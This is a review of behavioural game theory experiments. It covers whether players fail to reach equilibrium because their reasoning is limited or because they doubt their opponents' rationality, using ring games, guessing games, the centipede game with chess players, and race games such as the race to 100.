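As player 1, 38% of students chose the secure options in both rings against the computers, and 44% did so against human choices. Among students who stopped reasoning early, however, secure choices were more common against the computers. At order 1, 25% of students chose the secure options in the positions they had not solved, compared with 20% against human choices. At order 2, the figures were 43% and 24%.

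The secure options in these games also had the highest average payoff, so a level-1 player, who treats the opponent's choice as random, would pick the same ones. Students who chose them may therefore not have been acting out of caution, although caution makes sense against an opponent you know is rational but cannot predict. The groups also contain different students, because some who were at order 1 or 2 against people solved the whole ring against computers and so left the comparison. The seemingly cautious students also did not stand out in the guessing games, which had no secure option.

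### Taking away the doubt without a computer

Experimenters can also remove doubt about the opponent by having one person make both players' choices. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner did this in 2020 with a version of the two-player beauty contest. Subjects chose two numbers and were paid more for each the closer it was to a fraction of the two numbers' average. Choosing 0 twice is best because each number then equals its target. According to Chen and colleagues, 69% of subjects did not find this solution, even though they had no opponent to predict.

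This method works only when the equilibrium also gives the highest total payoff. In the ring above, the four players' equilibrium payoffs total 88. A person who collected all four payoffs could get 128 by choosing c, b, a and b as players 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively, so departing from the equilibrium would be perfectly rational.

In *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, Xu (2023) had online workers play ring games against themselves and against other workers at the same time. People who lack the ability to reason further should do equally badly in both tasks, while people who merely doubt others' reasoning should do better against themselves. Xu attributed the behavior of 76% of subjects to limited ability and that of 10% to low expectations of others. But anyone who copied their answers from one task to the other to save effort would also count as limited by ability.

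Jin kept the human opponents and changed the order of moves. A subject who chooses correctly as players 4 and 3 but not as player 2 may be unable to follow the chain of reasoning as far as player 4, or may doubt that player 3 will follow it. Jin therefore ran rings in which player 3 moved last, after seeing player 4's choice. Player 3 then had nothing to predict, and player 2 could count on a sensible reply as long as player 3 was rational. A subject who still chose wrongly as player 2 had evidently not worked out the chain. Jin used similar rings, in which player 2 moved last, to test subjects who had chosen wrongly only as player 1.

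Jin had usable data from 179 subjects. When everyone moved at once, 50 of them were at order 2 and 39 at order 3. At order 2, limited ability explained 21 cases and doubt about others explained another 21. At order 3, the numbers were 20 and 15. The other 12 subjects at these two orders fit neither description. At order 2, the doubters scored much higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test than the subjects who could not follow the chain of reasoning, which supports the distinction between doubt and limited ability. At order 3, there was no clear difference in scores.

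Jin cautions that the test measures whether people can trace the chain of best responses, not how many layers of "she thinks that he thinks" they can hold in mind. Letting one player see another's choice removes a layer, so someone might pass the test and still lose track of the reasoning when everyone moves at once. The measured share of people limited by ability is therefore a minimum.

In a 2020 experiment, Alaoui, Janezic and Penta explained the solution of a game to subjects. Chen and colleagues report that the explanation moved subjects toward higher levels of reasoning. This implies that ability had been limiting at least some of them, since people who already understood the game and were only responding to doubts about others should have learned nothing new from the explanation.

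Xu first had subjects play Jin's ring games against computers, telling them that the computers were rational and always played best responses. Even so, 90% could not play the equilibrium. Xu then taught some subjects iterated elimination and taught a control group how colors combine, to separate the effect of the lesson from that of practice. After the lesson on iterated elimination, 45% of subjects learned to play the equilibrium. Low-ability subjects who did not learn continued to overestimate both their performance and their improvement, so people who forecast optimizers poorly may be largely unaware of it.

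The dirty-faces puzzle tests whether people can learn from what a rational player does not do. Two players each see the other's face but not their own, and both know that at least one face is dirty. A player who sees a clean face can announce at once that their own is dirty, but a player who sees a dirty face has to wait. If the other player makes no announcement, the other player must also see a dirty face, so both faces are dirty.

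The last step works only if the other player reasons correctly. An ordinary person might stay silent out of confusion, and then subjects could infer nothing from the silence. Grehl and Tutić (2015) and Bayer and Renou (2016) therefore had subjects solve the puzzle with rational computer players, whose silence supports the inference the puzzle requires. The task is close to forecasting an optimizer, but subjects see the optimizer's behavior and have to infer what it knows, instead of predicting what it will do.

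### Telling people that a human opponent is clever

Experimenters have also varied how sophisticated human opponents appear to be. In the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, subjects faced one another, graduate students in economics at New York University, or players who chose at random. Alaoui and Penta (2016) matched subjects with humanities students or mathematics and science students, and with people who had scored high or low on a test. Chen and colleagues report that subjects in both experiments adjusted their play to this information about their opponents.

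Information about an opponent's skill is useful mainly to people who can work out what a skilled opponent would do. Jin cites a beauty-contest experiment by Gill and Prowse in which only subjects with higher cognitive ability responded to how able their opponents were. Georganas, Healy and Weber found a similar pattern in games where players try to undercut each other's numbers, but not in two-player guessing games. The pattern also matches the results with computer opponents.

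Descriptions of people are also much vaguer than descriptions of a computer's rule. Jin points out that subjects may interpret them differently. In a beauty contest, one subject might expect an economics student to choose 0, and another might expect 22.

### How much is limited reasoning and how much is doubt?

In Chen and colleagues' guessing games, 84% of students fell short of order 4 against human choices and 70% did against computers, so assuring students that the opponent was rational removed about a sixth of the shortfall. In the ring games, the share of player 2s who missed the equilibrium option in at least one ring fell from 77% to 63%, a drop of a little under a fifth. By this rough calculation, doubt about others accounts for about a fifth of the shortfall or less, and limited reasoning accounts for most of the rest.

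Other designs give quite different answers.

| Experiment | How it separates the causes | Limited reasoning | Doubt or other beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, guessing games | Computers compared with recorded human choices | About five sixths of the shortfall | About one sixth |
| Xu, online ring games | Playing oneself compared with playing others | 76% of subjects | 10% |
| Jin, subjects at orders 2 and 3 | One player sees another's choice before moving | 46% | 40% |
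| Friedenberg and Kneeland, ring games | Relabeled options | Not measured directly | At least 60% of subjects |

Jin's estimate differs from the first two partly because the samples differ. Jin classified only subjects who had shown that they could predict a rational player at least once. Chen and colleagues and Xu included all subjects, even those who stop at order 1, many of whom probably cannot go further.

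The estimate in the last row is harder to reconcile with the others. In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) looked for people who think carefully about how an opponent will choose without assuming that the opponent is rational. In one of their examples, player 1 has a dominant option, a. Against a, player 2's option b pays 16 and option d pays 14, so iterated elimination selects b. Against c, another of player 1's options, b pays 2 and d pays 20. If player 2 thinks there is a one-in-five chance that player 1 will choose c, say because a payoff there is player 1's lucky number, then b pays 13.2 on average and d pays 15.2, so player 2 should choose d.

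Counting rounds of elimination would place this player 2 at order 1, the same as someone who had ignored player 1 altogether. To tell the two apart, Friedenberg and Kneeland relabeled player 1's options in a second game. A player 2 who believes that player 1 has no method expects the same behavior under both sets of labels and makes the same choice in both games, while one who is thinking about player 1's method follows the relabeling and may switch. At least 60% of subjects reasoned further about their opponents' methods than about their opponents' rationality. These subjects earned more on average than the others, so their doubts about their opponents' rationality may have been well founded.

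If doubt alone had held back 60% of people, however, announcing that the opponent is rational should have moved far more than 14% of people to the solution. One possible explanation is that the gap Friedenberg and Kneeland measured is only a single step. Someone who can think about an opponent's method may still be unable to trace a chain through three opponents. Noise could also matter, because Lim and Xiong's subjects often changed their choices between identical games, and some random changes will look like a response to new labels.

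The experiments with computer opponents are the closest match to forecasting a known optimizer, and they suggest that limited reasoning causes more error than doubt about the opponent's rationality. That doubt matters more when people forecast other people's choices, but much of it is accurate.

### Did subjects believe the description?

The experiments with computers can separate limited ability from doubt about the opponent's rationality only if subjects understood and believed what the experimenters told them. If a student suspected that the computers made mistakes, that doubt would have affected their choices just as it does against people, but the experimenters would have wrongly attributed the effect to limited ability.

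Some students did take the description seriously. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 52 of the 293 reached order 4 in both the rings and the guessing games, which is hard to do by accident. Disbelief also can't explain why most people who chose both numbers themselves missed the solution. After Xu's lesson on how to solve the game, 45% of subjects began to play the equilibrium. A person who had understood the game all along but distrusted the computers would have had little reason to change after the lesson.

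It is harder to check whether participants understood the description. Chen and colleagues concede that a sentence about what a computer believes participants believe could confuse people who might otherwise have reasoned further. They also see the opposite risk, that the three lines might suggest the method of elimination to people who would not have thought of it. They propose giving the same description to participants who then play against humans, which would show how much the wording alone affects choices.

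Chen and colleagues suggest that people who expect a machine to outplay them may stop trying in a complex game such as Go. They argue that in their own games, a student who can reason only two steps still benefits from using both steps. A perfectly rational opponent will certainly avoid dominated options, so the student can rule those out and respond to what remains. This argument does not establish which of the remaining options the student should choose.

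Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, studied people who trust that the opponent is rational but may not be able to follow the opponent's reasoning. In one game the opponent had a dominant option, so anyone who believed the opponent was rational could predict the choice. The other game was worth more to players who could assign the opponent a specific number of reasoning steps, fewer than their own, as the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models assume. Subjects chose an option in each game and then stated how much playing that game was worth to them. Two further games controlled for other reasons to prefer the game with the dominant option.

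About half of the choices did not fit the step-by-step models, and the share was 64% among subjects who believed their opponent was rational. Many people seem able to accept that an opponent is rational without having a definite idea of what the opponent will do.

Halevy and colleagues also had participants play against both a doctoral student in economics and an undergraduate in any field. About 72% of participants reasoned the same way against both. Another 12% fitted the step-by-step models against the undergraduate but not against the doctoral student, and 16% did the reverse. The 12% should have been the larger group if people lose track mainly because an opponent seems cleverer than they are.

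## Would a rational player stop at once in the centipede game?

In most ring and guessing games, players choose before they see anything their opponents do. In the centipede game, two players take turns, so each sees the other's earlier choices and can use them as evidence of how the other thinks. Robert Rosenthal introduced the game in 1981 to show how counterintuitive backward induction can be, and Ken Binmore later named it after a version with 100 moves. Experimenters use much shorter versions.

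### Working back from the sixth move

On each turn, a player either stops, which ends the game, or passes. The table shows the earnings in dollars for a six-move version that two teams of economists tested on chess players.

| Game ends when | First mover earns | Second mover earns |
|---|---|---|
| First mover stops at move 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Second mover stops at move 2 | 2 | 8 |
| First mover stops at move 3 | 16 | 4 |
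| Second mover stops at move 4 | 8 | 32 |
| First mover stops at move 5 | 64 | 16 |
| Second mover stops at move 6 | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody stops | 256 | 64 |

At the sixth move, the second mover should stop, because stopping pays $128 and passing pays $64. The first mover can foresee this at the fifth move and should stop for $64, since passing leads to $32. The second mover can foresee that at the fourth move and prefers $32 to $16. By the same reasoning, the first mover takes $16 over $8 at the third move, the second mover takes $8 over $4 at the second, and the first mover takes $4 over $2 at the first. The game therefore ends at the first move, and the players receive a total of $5 instead of a possible $320.

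This conclusion depends on the first mover being nearly sure that the second mover will stop. Suppose the second mover passes with probability *q*, and the first mover plans to stop at the third move. Passing then earns an average of 2(1 − *q*) + 16*q*, or 2 + 14*q*, which is more than the $4 from stopping at once if *q* is above 1/7, or about 14%. The threshold is low because the first mover risks $2 for a chance to gain $12. It may be even lower for a first mover who is willing to continue beyond the third move.

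The amounts at stake double with every pass but keep the same proportions, so the threshold is 1/7 at each of the first five moves. The player at the sixth move doesn't need a forecast, because nobody moves after that.

### What a pass reveals

In 1995 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, the first mover stops at once. Rationality alone does not imply this, because even a selfish and fully rational player should pass if the opponent seems likely to pass next, as *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) points out. Aumann knew that the backward-induction argument sounds strange. *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) quotes his earlier remark that most people would say "if this is rationality, they want none of it."

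Philip Reny pointed out a difficulty with backward induction in 1992. Suppose both players begin with a common belief that they are rational, and that this belief implies stopping at the first move. If the first mover passes anyway, the second mover has seen something the belief ruled out, so the players can no longer share it. But backward induction relies on what they would do at the second move and later, which they reach only after a pass.

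Aumann and Reny don't contradict each other. Aumann's result describes play while common knowledge of rationality holds, and Reny asks what players should think after a move inconsistent with it. The second mover could treat the first mover's pass as a slip, continue to expect rational play, and stop. Or the second mover could conclude that the first mover doesn't reason by backward induction, and pass in the hope of earning $32. If the first mover thinks the chance of this second response is more than one in seven, passing is rational.

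In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson gave a different argument for passing. They studied the repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating the other, although both would do better if neither cheated. In their model, a small chance that the opponent is cooperative by nature gives selfish players a reason to cooperate for a while.

Suppose that 5% of players are committed to always passing, the rest are rational and want only money, and everyone knows this. At the fifth move, a selfish first mover should pass only if there is at least a one-in-seven chance that the second mover is committed. The initial 5% is too low, so the decision depends on what the first mover can infer from the second mover's pass at the fourth move. If selfish second movers always stopped at the fourth move, a pass would prove that the player was committed. The first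 mover would then pass too, and selfish second movers would regret having stopped. If selfish second movers always passed at the fourth move, the first mover would learn nothing from a pass and would stop at the fifth, and selfish second movers would regret having passed.

In equilibrium, selfish second movers therefore use a mixed strategy, choosing at random with set probabilities. They pass just often enough that 35% of all second movers pass at the fourth move. Committed passers are 5% of all second movers, so they make up exactly one in seven of those who pass. Selfish first movers also randomize, at the fifth move. At the third move, they pass because the 35% chance that the opponent will pass next is well above the threshold. Everyone passes at the first two moves as well, so nobody stops before the fourth move, even though 95% of the players are selfish and rational.

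### The first experiments

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) ran four-move and six-move versions with students for real money. Iriberri and colleagues report that only 37 of the 662 games ended at the first move. According to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, just one of the 138 subjects stopped at every opportunity, and nine passed even at the last move. The four-move game started with piles of 40 and 10 cents. A first mover who stopped immediately in all ten games would have earned $7, including a $3 participation fee, while one subject earned $75 in under an hour.

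Inexperienced players were the most willing to pass. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010), in *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games*, looked only at each subject's first game and found that nobody stopped at the first move. Games most often ended at the third move in the four-move version and at the fifth move in the six-move version.

McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results with a model much like the one above, in which selfish players believe there is a small chance of meeting an altruist. They estimated that chance at about 5% and also allowed for errors in people's actions and beliefs. Even someone who puts a weight of 7/9 on their own earnings and only 2/9 on the other player's counts as an altruist in this sense, because they are willing to pass at the last move. In the table above, stopping at the sixth move is worth 7/9 × 128 + 2/9 × 32 to such a person, and passing is worth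 7/9 × 64 + 2/9 × 256. Both come to about 107.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Mark Fey then tested this explanation in a game whose total stays at $3.20. The two piles start equal, and each pass moves a quarter of the smaller pile to the larger one. Passing makes the split less equal without adding money, so an altruist has no reason to pass and selfish players have no altruists to imitate. Yet over half the games continued past the first move, although they ended quickly after that.

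Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey proposed instead that people make mistakes and know that others do too. In their model, the quantal response equilibrium, players are less likely to make a mistake the more it would reduce their payoff. A player may pass at first in the hope that their opponent is prone to mistakes. The model fitted both the growing and the constant-total games without assuming that any players were altruists.

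### Two groups of chess players

Strong chess players are used to working out the consequences of moves and know that other strong players do the same. If people pass because they can't reason backward, or because they doubt that their opponents can, chess players should stop early.

*Field Centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) found that chess players do stop at once. Its subjects played the six-move game at tournaments in Spain, against opponents they knew to be chess players. Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020) breaks down the data from that experiment by chess title. Levitt and colleagues repeated the experiment at two tournaments in the United States and got almost the opposite result.

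| First movers who stopped at move 1 | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All chess players | 69% of 211 | 3.9% of 102 |
| Grandmasters | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |
| International Masters | 22 of 29 | 0 of 12 |
| Lower master titles | 11 of 15 | 2 of 32 |

The American players can't have passed merely because they were unable to reason backward. Fifteen of them had made no mistakes in two counting games that a player can win by backward induction. Ten of the fifteen moved first in the centipede game, and none of the ten stopped at the first move. The fifteen together stopped at only 17% of their opportunities, less often than players who had solved one of the counting games but made mistakes.

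The experiments differed in what the players knew about each other. Levitt and colleagues kept opponents in separate rooms and did not tell them who they were facing. The players probably guessed that it was someone else from the tournament, but they could not be sure, and a slight doubt can be enough to justify passing.

Levitt and colleagues also had each pair play the counting games together, which could have encouraged cooperation. But they did not tell players in advance that there would be more games, and only 1.9% of pairs that started with the centipede game stopped at the first move.

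Customs at the tournaments may have mattered more. Levitt and colleagues report that chess players often agree to a draw when it suits both, and that some agree before a game to split the prize money 60–40. One Grandmaster who guessed that his opponent was a fellow competitor explained, "this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue." His game reached the final move. But Levitt and colleagues did not compare tournaments with different customs, and players in Spain may well make similar deals.

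A chess title may also be weaker evidence of rationality than Palacios-Huerta and Volij assumed. Kawagoe and Takizawa doubt that chess players are good subjects for testing backward induction. ChessBase notes that excellent players don't calculate much further ahead than amateurs but have learned thousands of patterns that help them spot the moves worth considering, a skill specific to chess. This could explain why Grandmasters in the United States did not stand out, but not why every Grandmaster in Spain stopped at once.

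The gap might also come from the players' expectations, which can be self-fulfilling. Whether passing pays better than stopping depends on how many others at the tournament pass, so small differences in what players expected could have led two similar groups to behave very differently. Neither team asked the players for forecasts, so this remains a conjecture.

### When students faced chess players

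Palacios-Huerta and Volij also ran a laboratory experiment in which each subject played ten games. Pairs of chess players were soon stopping at the first move, while pairs of students continued to pass. Only 3% of the games between students ended at the first move, according to Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013). Immediate stopping was ten times as common when students faced chess players, which implies a rate of about 30%. Chess players stopped at once less often against students than against each other.

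A student's reasoning ability doesn't depend on who the opponent is, so the increase must have come from what the students expected of their opponents. Palacios-Huerta and Volij conclude that players' rationality and their assessment of the opponent's rationality explain the results better than altruism does. Some of these expectations may have come from experience, because a student who passed to a chess player would often have seen the game end at the second move. But the first mover still passed in about seven games out of ten.

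### Altruism, mistakes or limited reasoning?

In the usual centipede games, altruists, error-prone players and people who reason only a few steps ahead all tend to pass. Iriberri and colleagues therefore designed 16 games in which these explanations for passing predict different choices. In some games the total payoff grew, and in others it stayed constant, shrank or moved up and down. Subjects wrote down where they would stop in each game and learned nothing about anyone else's choices until the end. The researchers then estimated how many subjects each explanation fitted best.

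In most of the games, about 10% of subjects stopped at the first move. The level-k model and the quantal response equilibrium explained most of the other choices, each for different subjects. Altruism and other concerns about the opponent's earnings explained very little, and so did the idea that selfish players imitate a few committed passers. The experiment put the imitation idea at some disadvantage, because subjects who wrote down their plans in advance never saw an opponent pass.

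The level-k model shows how much reasoning it takes to stop at once. Suppose level-0 players choose at random on every turn. A level-1 first mover then expects the other player to pass with a 50% chance each time, which is far above the threshold of 1/7, so this player never stops. A level-1 second mover passes until the sixth move and then stops. Applying the same rule to the payoffs in the first table gives the following plans.

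| Level | First mover stops at | Second mover stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Move 6 |
| 2 | Move 5 | Move 6 |
| 3 | Move 5 | Move 4 |
| 4 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
| 5 | Move 3 | Move 2 |
| 6 | Move 1 | Move 2 |

A first mover needs six levels of reasoning to stop at once, but most people in beauty-contest games seem to use one or two. Kawagoe and Takizawa found that the level-k model predicted subjects' first games better than a quantal response model did, even when the latter included altruists.

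Altruism does seem to matter at the end of the game. Of the 19 chess players who reached the sixth move in Levitt and colleagues' experiment, 7 passed and gave up $64 each. No forecast can explain that choice, because the sixth move is the last. They were only 7 of the 102 second movers, which may be why altruism explains so little of the play as a whole. But selfish players would have stopped earlier in many of the games, so generous players were much more common among those who reached the sixth move than in the whole group.

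### Learning from a pass

The level-k model has the problem that Reny identified. A level-7 second mover is certain that the first mover is at level 6 and will stop immediately. If the first mover passes, the model has no rule for what the second mover should then believe.

Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, solve this by extending the cognitive hierarchy model to games in which players take turns. After every move, players revise their beliefs about which lower level the opponent is at. Since level-0 players might make any move, players never see a move they had thought impossible.

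If people reason 1.25 steps on average, the model implies that a level-2 second mover believes level-0 and level-1 players are in the ratio 4:5. Level-0 first movers pass half the time and level-1 first movers always pass, so the ratio becomes 2:5 after one pass and 1:5 after two. The second mover's estimate of the chance that the opponent is choosing at random therefore falls from 44% to 29% and then to 17%. Each pass is evidence that the opponent is thinking, though only one step ahead, whereas under backward induction it would look like evidence of irrationality.

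The model also predicts that people will stop earlier when they play move by move than when they choose a stopping point in advance. A level-0 player who decides at random on each of three turns has a one in eight chance of passing every time. One who picks at random among four plans (stopping on the first, second or third turn, or never) has a one in four chance of picking "never". More sophisticated players therefore expect more passing when opponents choose plans in advance, and pass for longer themselves. Lin and Palfrey checked this prediction against an experiment that García-Pola and colleagues published in 2020. Play ended earlier when people moved in turn in the three games where the model predicted a difference, and there was no difference in the fourth game, where the model predicted none.

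Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, ran a larger test with 192 people and six games, one of which had the payoffs in the first table on a different scale. Games ended on average at move 4.00 when subjects chose a stopping point in advance and at move 3.86 when they played in turn. The model correctly predicted the direction of this difference, but the difference was small and did not vary across games as predicted. It averaged 0.12 moves in the three games chosen for a large predicted effect and 0.17 in the three chosen for a small one. A version of the model in which people also make mistakes fitted the results better.

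Neither experiment directly measured how people revise their beliefs after a pass. *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games* (Wang, 2015) measured this with 120 students at the University of Pittsburgh, who played a three-move game for 15 rounds. Second movers estimated how likely the first mover was to have each combination of plan and forecast. If the first mover passed, the second mover was told and estimated again.

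A first mover may rationally pass if they expect the second mover to pass too and plan to stop at the third move. But after a pass, few second movers were certain that this was why the first mover had passed. That supports Reny's claim that a pass weakens belief in the other player's rationality. However, certainty is a demanding standard, and a second mover who was 90% sure that the first mover was rational would not have met it.

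### Is passing a failed forecast or a correct one?

When the total grows and the opponents are ordinary people, passing at the first move is usually based on a correct forecast. The U.S. chess players who passed at the first move earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they would have earned by stopping. The stopping rates that Levitt and colleagues report at each move also let us calculate what every plan would have earned against these players. The second mover's figures assume that the first mover passes at move 1.

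| First mover's plan | Average earnings | Second mover's plan | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at move 1 | $4 | Stop at move 2 | $8 |
| Stop at move 3 | $15 | Stop at move 4 | $27 |
| Stop at move 5 | $40 | Stop at move 6 | $51 |
| Never stop | $69 | Never stop | $30 |

An optimizer with accurate beliefs would have passed at every move as first mover, and as second mover would have passed twice and then stopped. Its choices would have matched the generous players' until the sixth move. The $69 figure depends on the 19 people who reached the last move, but the case for passing at the first move doesn't, because about 90% of second movers passed at the second move and one in seven would have been enough to justify it.

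In the constant-total game, passing at the first move was a mistake. Stopping at once pays $1.60. A first mover who passes and plans to stop at the third move gets $1.20 if the second mover stops and $2.30 if the second mover passes. On average, that plan beats stopping at once only if the second mover passes more than 36% of the time. According to Kawagoe and Takizawa's figures, 72% of first movers passed in the first round of the six-move version, but only about 24% of their opponents then passed. Planning to stop at the fifth move wouldn't have helped, because even if every remaining opponent had passed again, the average payoff would have been about $1.56. These first movers either overestimated how often others would pass or chose without much of a forecast.

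Wang's experiment compared a game in which the total payoff grew with one in which it stayed constant, using payoffs that made the thresholds for passing the same in both. First movers passed more often when the total grew, and more often expected the second mover to pass. In both games, at least about 80% of choices were best responses to the player's own stated beliefs, and the share was higher when the total was constant. So most people who passed were acting on a forecast, but some passed in the growing game even though they expected the other player to stop. Wang attributes this to players who value a larger total for its own sake.

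Forecasting the other player correctly doesn't guarantee a good choice. Maroo and Vemuri (2026), in *When Are Social Ties Associated with Strategic Behavior?*, had pairs of students play for points and predict each other's moves. On average, pairs of strangers stopped after 1.96 rounds, and the player waiting for the other's move expected a stop at round 1.93. These two numbers could not differ much, because the students made predictions only for turns the game reached. The pile of points doubled with every pass, and the player who stopped took 65% of it. Stopping in the first round earned 65 points, while passing earned 70 even if the other player stopped next, so players who stopped in the first round gave up points even if their forecasts were right.

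It is less clear whether the Grandmasters in Spain were right to stop. Eleven International and Federation Masters in the same experiment passed at the first move. Eight of their opponents stopped at the second move, leaving those masters with $2 each. The other three opponents passed, and the masters then stopped and took $16 each. The eleven averaged $5.82, more than the $4 each Grandmaster took. With only eleven games, this could easily be luck, since one fewer pass by an opponent would have lowered the average to about $4.55. But 22 of the 26 Grandmasters faced untitled opponents, and many untitled players at these tournaments passed when they moved first. To stop at once, an optimizer playing as a Grandmaster would have had to be more than six-sevenths sure that such an opponent would stop at the second move.

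## Can people find and predict winning play in games of successive moves?

Most people miss the winning play when they first meet a game of successive moves, but many find it with practice or a short lesson. Race games give the clearest evidence. In these games, two players take turns adding a small number to a running total, and whoever reaches the target wins. One of the players can always force a win, whatever the opponent believes or wants, so anyone who can solve the game knows how an optimizer will play from a winning position. In the centipede game, by contrast, a rational player might stop or pass, depending on what it expects of the other player.

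### The race to 100

Levitt and colleagues had their American chess players play two races to 100 as well as the centipede game. Players added 1 to 9 on each turn in one race and 1 to 10 in the other. The player who brought the total to exactly 100 won $10, and the opponent won nothing.

With steps of 1 to 10, a player who reaches 89 can force a win, because the opponent has to leave the total between 90 and 99, and 100 is then one move away. A player who reaches 78 can get to 89 by answering the opponent's move with the number that makes the two moves add up to 11. Subtracting 11 repeatedly gives the other key totals, 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 and 1, so the first player should open with 1. With steps of 1 to 9, the two moves add up to 10, and the key totals are 10, 20, 30 and so on. The first player can't reach 10 in one move, so the second player can always win.

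Levitt and colleagues counted a game as solved from the point at which one player reached a key total and never missed another.

| Share of games | Steps of 1 to 9 | Steps of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first key total | 57% | 13% |
| Solved by the second key total | 66% | 21% |
| Solved only at one of the last two key totals before 100 | 21% | 66% |

The same method solves both races, so the gap is surprising. Levitt and colleagues suggest that round numbers make the pattern easier to see. A player who keeps losing to someone who lands on 60, 70 and 80 will probably notice, while 56, 67 and 78 don't look like a pattern. Some players may therefore have solved the easier race by recognizing round numbers rather than reasoning backward. The 13% in the harder race are stronger evidence of backward reasoning, because a player could open with 1 by luck but is unlikely to hit all eight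 other key totals that way.

Chess skill helped a little. Grandmasters took their first chance to solve the game 50% of the time in the easier race and 20% in the harder one, compared with 39% and 10% for all players. Grandmasters who missed that chance then did poorly. Even near the end, a quarter of the players who could have moved to 89, a winning position, did not.

Playing the 1-to-9 race first helped pairs solve the harder race, which they did by the time the total reached 12 in 29% of games, compared with 14% for pairs who hadn't played the easier one. Playing the harder race first slightly reduced success in the easier one. Playing the centipede game first also seemed to hurt. Pairs who did so solved the harder race on the opening move 6% of the time, compared with 20% for pairs who started with the races. Levitt and colleagues think the centipede game may have made players think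 about cooperation, though the players may also just have been tired.

Success in the races was a poor predictor of how people played the centipede game. Eighty-seven players solved neither race before the last key total. They stopped at about 15% of their opportunities in the centipede game, about as often as the fifteen players who made no mistakes in the races. If people passed mainly because they couldn't reason backward, the weakest players in the races should have passed much more often than the strongest.

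The races test planning better than they test forecasting. As Levitt and colleagues note, a player only has to think back through their own moves, without working out the opponent's best reply. The solution alone also can't predict which move an optimizer will make from a losing total, because every move from there loses against perfect play.

### How novices find the solution

In *Experience and insight in the Race game*, Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010) had 72 people play twenty rounds of a shorter race. The total started at 1, players added 1 to 3 on each turn, and the target was 15, so the key totals were 3, 7 and 11. Each person kept the same opponent throughout. Whoever won more rounds received $20, and players who tied received $4 each.

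On the opening move of the first round, 59% of players missed the key total. A player choosing at random would have missed it about 66% of the time, so hardly anyone began with a useful plan. The table shows how often players missed a key total they could have reached.

| Key total | Missed in rounds 1–10 | Missed in rounds 11–20 | Average round of the last miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 12% | 8.1 |
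| 7 | 34% | 4% | 4.7 |
| 11 | 9% | 1% | 1.4 |

Players always moved to 15 when they could. In the final round, they made one mistake in 145 moves from winning positions. All of them described the correct strategy when the experimenters asked how they had played.

People learned the solution from the end of the game backward. To see how, Gneezy and colleagues had another 16 people think aloud while they played ten rounds. One of them solved the game before making a move. The other 15 began by looking forward and said they wanted to see what would happen. Five of the 16 listed long sequences of possible moves, but there were too many to follow, so they dropped some arbitrarily. They often did this by wishful thinking, assuming their opponent would probably make a reply that let them win. This forecasting error is especially damaging because a competent opponent would never make that reply.

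Players made the breakthrough when one of them had to move from 11 and saw that every option lost. The opponent usually saw this too. In a later round, players realized that 7 was also a losing position because the next player could move to 11, and later still they worked out that 3 was one too. All 16 players recognized that 11 and 7 were losing positions, but four never said that 3 was.

The time people took to move fits this account. The 72 players in the main experiment spent an average of 9.2 seconds on moves from losing positions, where their choice made no difference, and 6.7 seconds on moves from winning ones. Even players who had stopped making mistakes took longer when the end was further away. They took about 4 seconds when they could win at once and 6.6 when they could reach 11. Like the people who thought aloud, they seem to have rechecked the whole chain of moves each time instead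 of remembering that 11 wins.

Many players could apply the method to a new game. Gneezy and colleagues had 52 of them play a race to 17 with steps of 1 to 4, in which the key totals are 2, 7 and 12. Someone who had only memorized the original game's key totals, 3, 7 and 11, would have made mistakes. Players missed the first key total 26% of the time over ten rounds, half as often as in the first ten rounds of the original game, even though the new game allowed more wrong moves. After the sixth round, nobody made a mistake.

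Butler, Dufwenberg and Sundaram (2010), in *Epiphany in the Game of 21*, separated two insights that a player needs: that the game may have a solution, and what the solution is. Their players added 1 or 2 at a time in a race to 21, where the key totals are the multiples of 3, and in a race to 6, which takes only two steps of reasoning. Those who played the short race first were more likely to realize that the long one had a solution, and more likely to find it. According to Levitt and colleagues, only 14% of players solved a game of this kind on their first move in the first round.

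Gneezy and colleagues' recordings show that most people worked out the solution over several rounds, one key total at a time, although this kind of learning can look sudden from the outside. Chen and Krajbich (2017) point out that models in which people gradually repeat whatever has worked before don't describe it well. Someone who has to forecast a perfect player just once, without practice, has no earlier rounds to learn from.

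### Betting on a weak opponent

In *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, Rampal (2020) studied whether people who have mastered a race game change their play when they expect the opponent to make mistakes. In his game, two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second player can always win by taking enough items to bring each round's total to four, which leaves the opponent with five items and then one.

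Before each game, both players said whether they wanted to go first or second, and the experimenter carried out one of the two choices at random. Winning earned 500 units for a player who went first and 200 for a player who went second, while losing earned 50. The player who went first could win only if the opponent made a mistake. If the opponent makes a mistake with probability *p*, going first earns 50 + 450*p* on average. This is more than the 200 that a player who makes no mistakes is sure to earn by going second when *p* is above one third, so an optimizer should choose to go first only against a sufficiently weak opponent.

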